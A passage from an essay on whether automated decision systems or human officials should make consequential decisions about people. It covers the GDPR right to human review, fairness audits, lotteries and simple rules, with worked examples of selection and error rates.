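People can also recognise when a rule doesn't fit. Narayanan cites Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein, who point out that an official facing an unfamiliar case can rethink what the policy means, whereas software applies what it has already learned, possibly with misplaced confidence.

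But officials can use this ability only if their employer lets them. Narayanan describes a Facebook moderator, Viana Ferguson, who saw a photo of a white family with a Black child under a caption about a home needing a pet. She knew the post was racist but had no more freedom than a program to remove it, because neither the picture nor the caption broke a rule by itself and she couldn't persuade her manager.

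Part of this argument is law in Europe. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Where a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and demand that a human step in.

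The word "solely" excludes most of the decisions in the earlier cases, because an official made the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, when it ruled that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the rule to let companies use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision.

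The UK loosened its version with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets organisations make most significant decisions by software alone, as long as they tell people, let them contest the result, and let them ask for human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

California's privacy regulator adopted its rules in 2025, and businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. A business that uses software to replace human judgement in areas such as lending, housing or employment must tell people beforehand and generally let them either opt out or appeal to a human reviewer. The rules apply to businesses, so they would not cover a court or a welfare office.

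None of these laws requires the human to be fairer or more accurate than the software. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq considers several justifications for such a right, including accuracy and people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons. He finds that none supports a general right and proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead.

Huq is probably right about accuracy, but accuracy doesn't settle who should be accountable for a decision. A parent accused of fraud needs to know why, and needs a way to dispute the facts and reach someone who can change the result. An agency can provide all of this while using software, and relying only on people doesn't guarantee it. But it costs money, and Wang and colleagues argue that proper explanations and appeals use up much of the saving that made the software attractive. None of the eight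 systems they examined seemed to offer enough of either.

### Whether repairing software delays reform

Some employers have job applicants play computer games or answer questions on video while software judges their personality. Narayanan doubts that many of these tools work. Journalists who tested one found that it gave the same video a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf or glasses. Yet vendors advertise that their products have passed audits for bias. He calls fairness work on such tools "a bandage for a bandage", since the tool already covers up that employers don't know how to choose staff.

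An audit of selection rates can't detect this failure. Software that scored applicants at random would pass, because it would select about the same share of every group. Passing would reassure people that the tool was fair without showing that it measured anything.

Ben Green (2022) argues more broadly in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that the standard approach goes wrong by looking only at the moment of decision. A college that judges all applicants by their test scores treats them equally at that moment, but reproduces the inequality of the schools they came from. Calling the college's procedure fair can make the whole arrangement, including the unequal schools, seem legitimate.

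Green warns that reformers who choose only between a superficially fair algorithm and no algorithm may leave the status quo in place. He recommends reducing both the inequalities that exist before a decision and the harm that follows from it.

Reducing the harm caused by a high-risk flag can narrow racial disparities even if every error rate stays the same. In Chouldechova's model of sentencing, cutting the extra penalty for a flag from ten months to one would reduce the average racial difference in penalties among people who would not reoffend from about two months to about six days. The reduction would be the same whether software or a judge did the flagging.

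It is much less certain whether repairing software delays such changes. Narayanan concedes that this is hard to test, and that fairness work may simply be ineffective. A place that adopts a risk score may already have more support for reform than one that doesn't, so comparing the two would reveal little about the score's effect. The history of bail supports both sides, since Illinois ended money bail without relying on a score and New Jersey largely ended it while adopting one.

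Withdrawing software can also delay reform. After Amsterdam ended its pilot of Smart Check, the city's repeatedly postponed report on human bias attracted far less attention than the software had.

### Ending the selection

Wang and colleagues write that removing hiring software without changing the institution around it does nothing to fix the underlying problem. If people object to the selection itself, the remedy is to end it. For example, a city could offer help to everyone who qualifies, or a state could stop detaining people accused of minor offences.

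This is cheapest where selecting people costs a lot and works badly. Narayanan cites research by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under some conditions, an agency does more good by helping more people than by predicting who needs help most. The reasoning is easy to follow in a simple case. Suppose an agency would spend a share *s* of its budget on screening, that a share *v* of the people it then chose would be in serious need, and that a share *p* of all applicants are. Screening reaches more people in serious need only if:

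(1 − *s*) × *v* > *p*

If screening takes 20% of the budget and 40% of applicants are in serious need, screening helps more people in serious need only if they make up more than half of those it selects. Otherwise the agency should drop the screening and help as many applicants as it can afford, in any order. If the budget covers every applicant, nobody in need misses out.

Ending the selection doesn't remove the harm it was meant to prevent. If a court stops detaining people, no innocent defendant goes to jail, but detention no longer prevents any defendant from committing a new crime. The victims of those crimes may come mostly from the same neighbourhoods as the defendants.

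### Drawing lots

If an agency can't help or investigate everyone, it can choose at random. Suppose a group has *N* members and a base rate of *p*, and a lottery flags each member with probability *q*. On average:

- *pN* members have the outcome, and the lottery flags *q* × *pN* of them. It misses the rest, so the false negative rate is 1 − *q*.
- (1 − *p*)*N* members do not have the outcome, and the lottery flags *q* × (1 − *p*)*N* of them, so the false positive rate is *q*.
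- The lottery flags *qN* people in total, of whom *q* × *pN* have the outcome. The predictive value is therefore *p*, the base rate.

A lottery gives every group the same selection rate and the same error rates, because none of these depends on the group's base rate. But predictive value differs between groups when their base rates do, so even an impartial lottery then violates one of the fairness criteria.

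A lottery's unequal predictive value may be harmless. Equal predictive value matters when people treat a flag as evidence about the person flagged, and they have no reason to treat a lottery pick that way as long as they remember it was random.

The larger problem is how many people a lottery gets wrong. Take the two groups of 1,000 from the Broward County section, with base rates of 50% and 20%, and the decider whose flags were right 60% of the time in both. That decider flagged 700 people. A lottery that flags 700 of the 2,000 has *q* = 35%:

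| | Original decider | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 420 | 245 |
| Wrong flags | 280 | 455 |
| False positive rate, 50% group | 40% | 35% |
| False positive rate, 20% group | 10% | 35% |

The lottery achieves equality mainly by making innocent people in the 20% group worse off, while innocent people in the other group benefit only slightly. This is a poor trade-off for a burden such as detention, and Wang and colleagues also doubt that lotteries suit bail.

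They recommend partial lotteries for scarce opportunities such as college places and research grants, with a random draw among everyone who meets a minimum standard. This works well when selectors can tell from the evidence who is capable but not who is best. But a lottery doesn't remove disparities in who meets the standard. If 60% of one group and 40% of another qualify, and half of those who qualify win a place, the groups' selection rates are 30% and 20%.

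A small random sample is useful even to an agency that keeps its software, because it shows what happens to people the model would not have flagged. Lighthouse Reports used such a sample to estimate the mistakes that Sweden's benefits model had missed.

### Choosing by a simple rule

When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, the US gave priority to broad categories of people. Health workers were among the first, partly because of their risk and partly because they had earned it. Otherwise, older groups generally came before younger ones. A model that ranked everybody by their risk of death might have saved more lives, but it would not have accounted for what society owed to health workers. People could also understand the categories well enough to argue about them.

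Simple rules needn't be much less accurate than machine learning. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that formulas someone can work out by hand predict about as well across a range of tasks. But officials seldom check whether the categories in their rules achieve anything, and well-organised groups can lobby to be included. A rule also divides people into those it selects and those it doesn't, so the same mathematical limits on fairness apply. Harris County's old bail schedule was a simple, public rule, yet it kept poor people in jail.

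### Arguments that do not depend on people being fairer

If a careful study found that an agency's staff and its software made the same mistakes about every group at the same rates, inherited bias would be no reason to prefer the staff. The risk of uniform errors would still be a reason if staff members made their mistakes about different people and applicants had several chances.

The argument that someone must be able to explain and correct a decision would also still hold, because people are owed an explanation even when error rates are equal. It supports requiring reasons, appeals and officials with real authority, all of which are compatible with software. The claim that repairing algorithms delays reform would be no weaker, but it would still need evidence.

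The objection to judging people by predictions holds up best against the replies, but it doesn't support returning to human judgement. If it is wrong to investigate a family because of what people like them have done, the agency should stop doing so, whether an algorithm or a caseworker chooses the families. Amsterdam's Participation Council had objected to the city's distrust of welfare applicants as well as to Smart Check, so it got only part of what it wanted when the city went back to using caseworkers.
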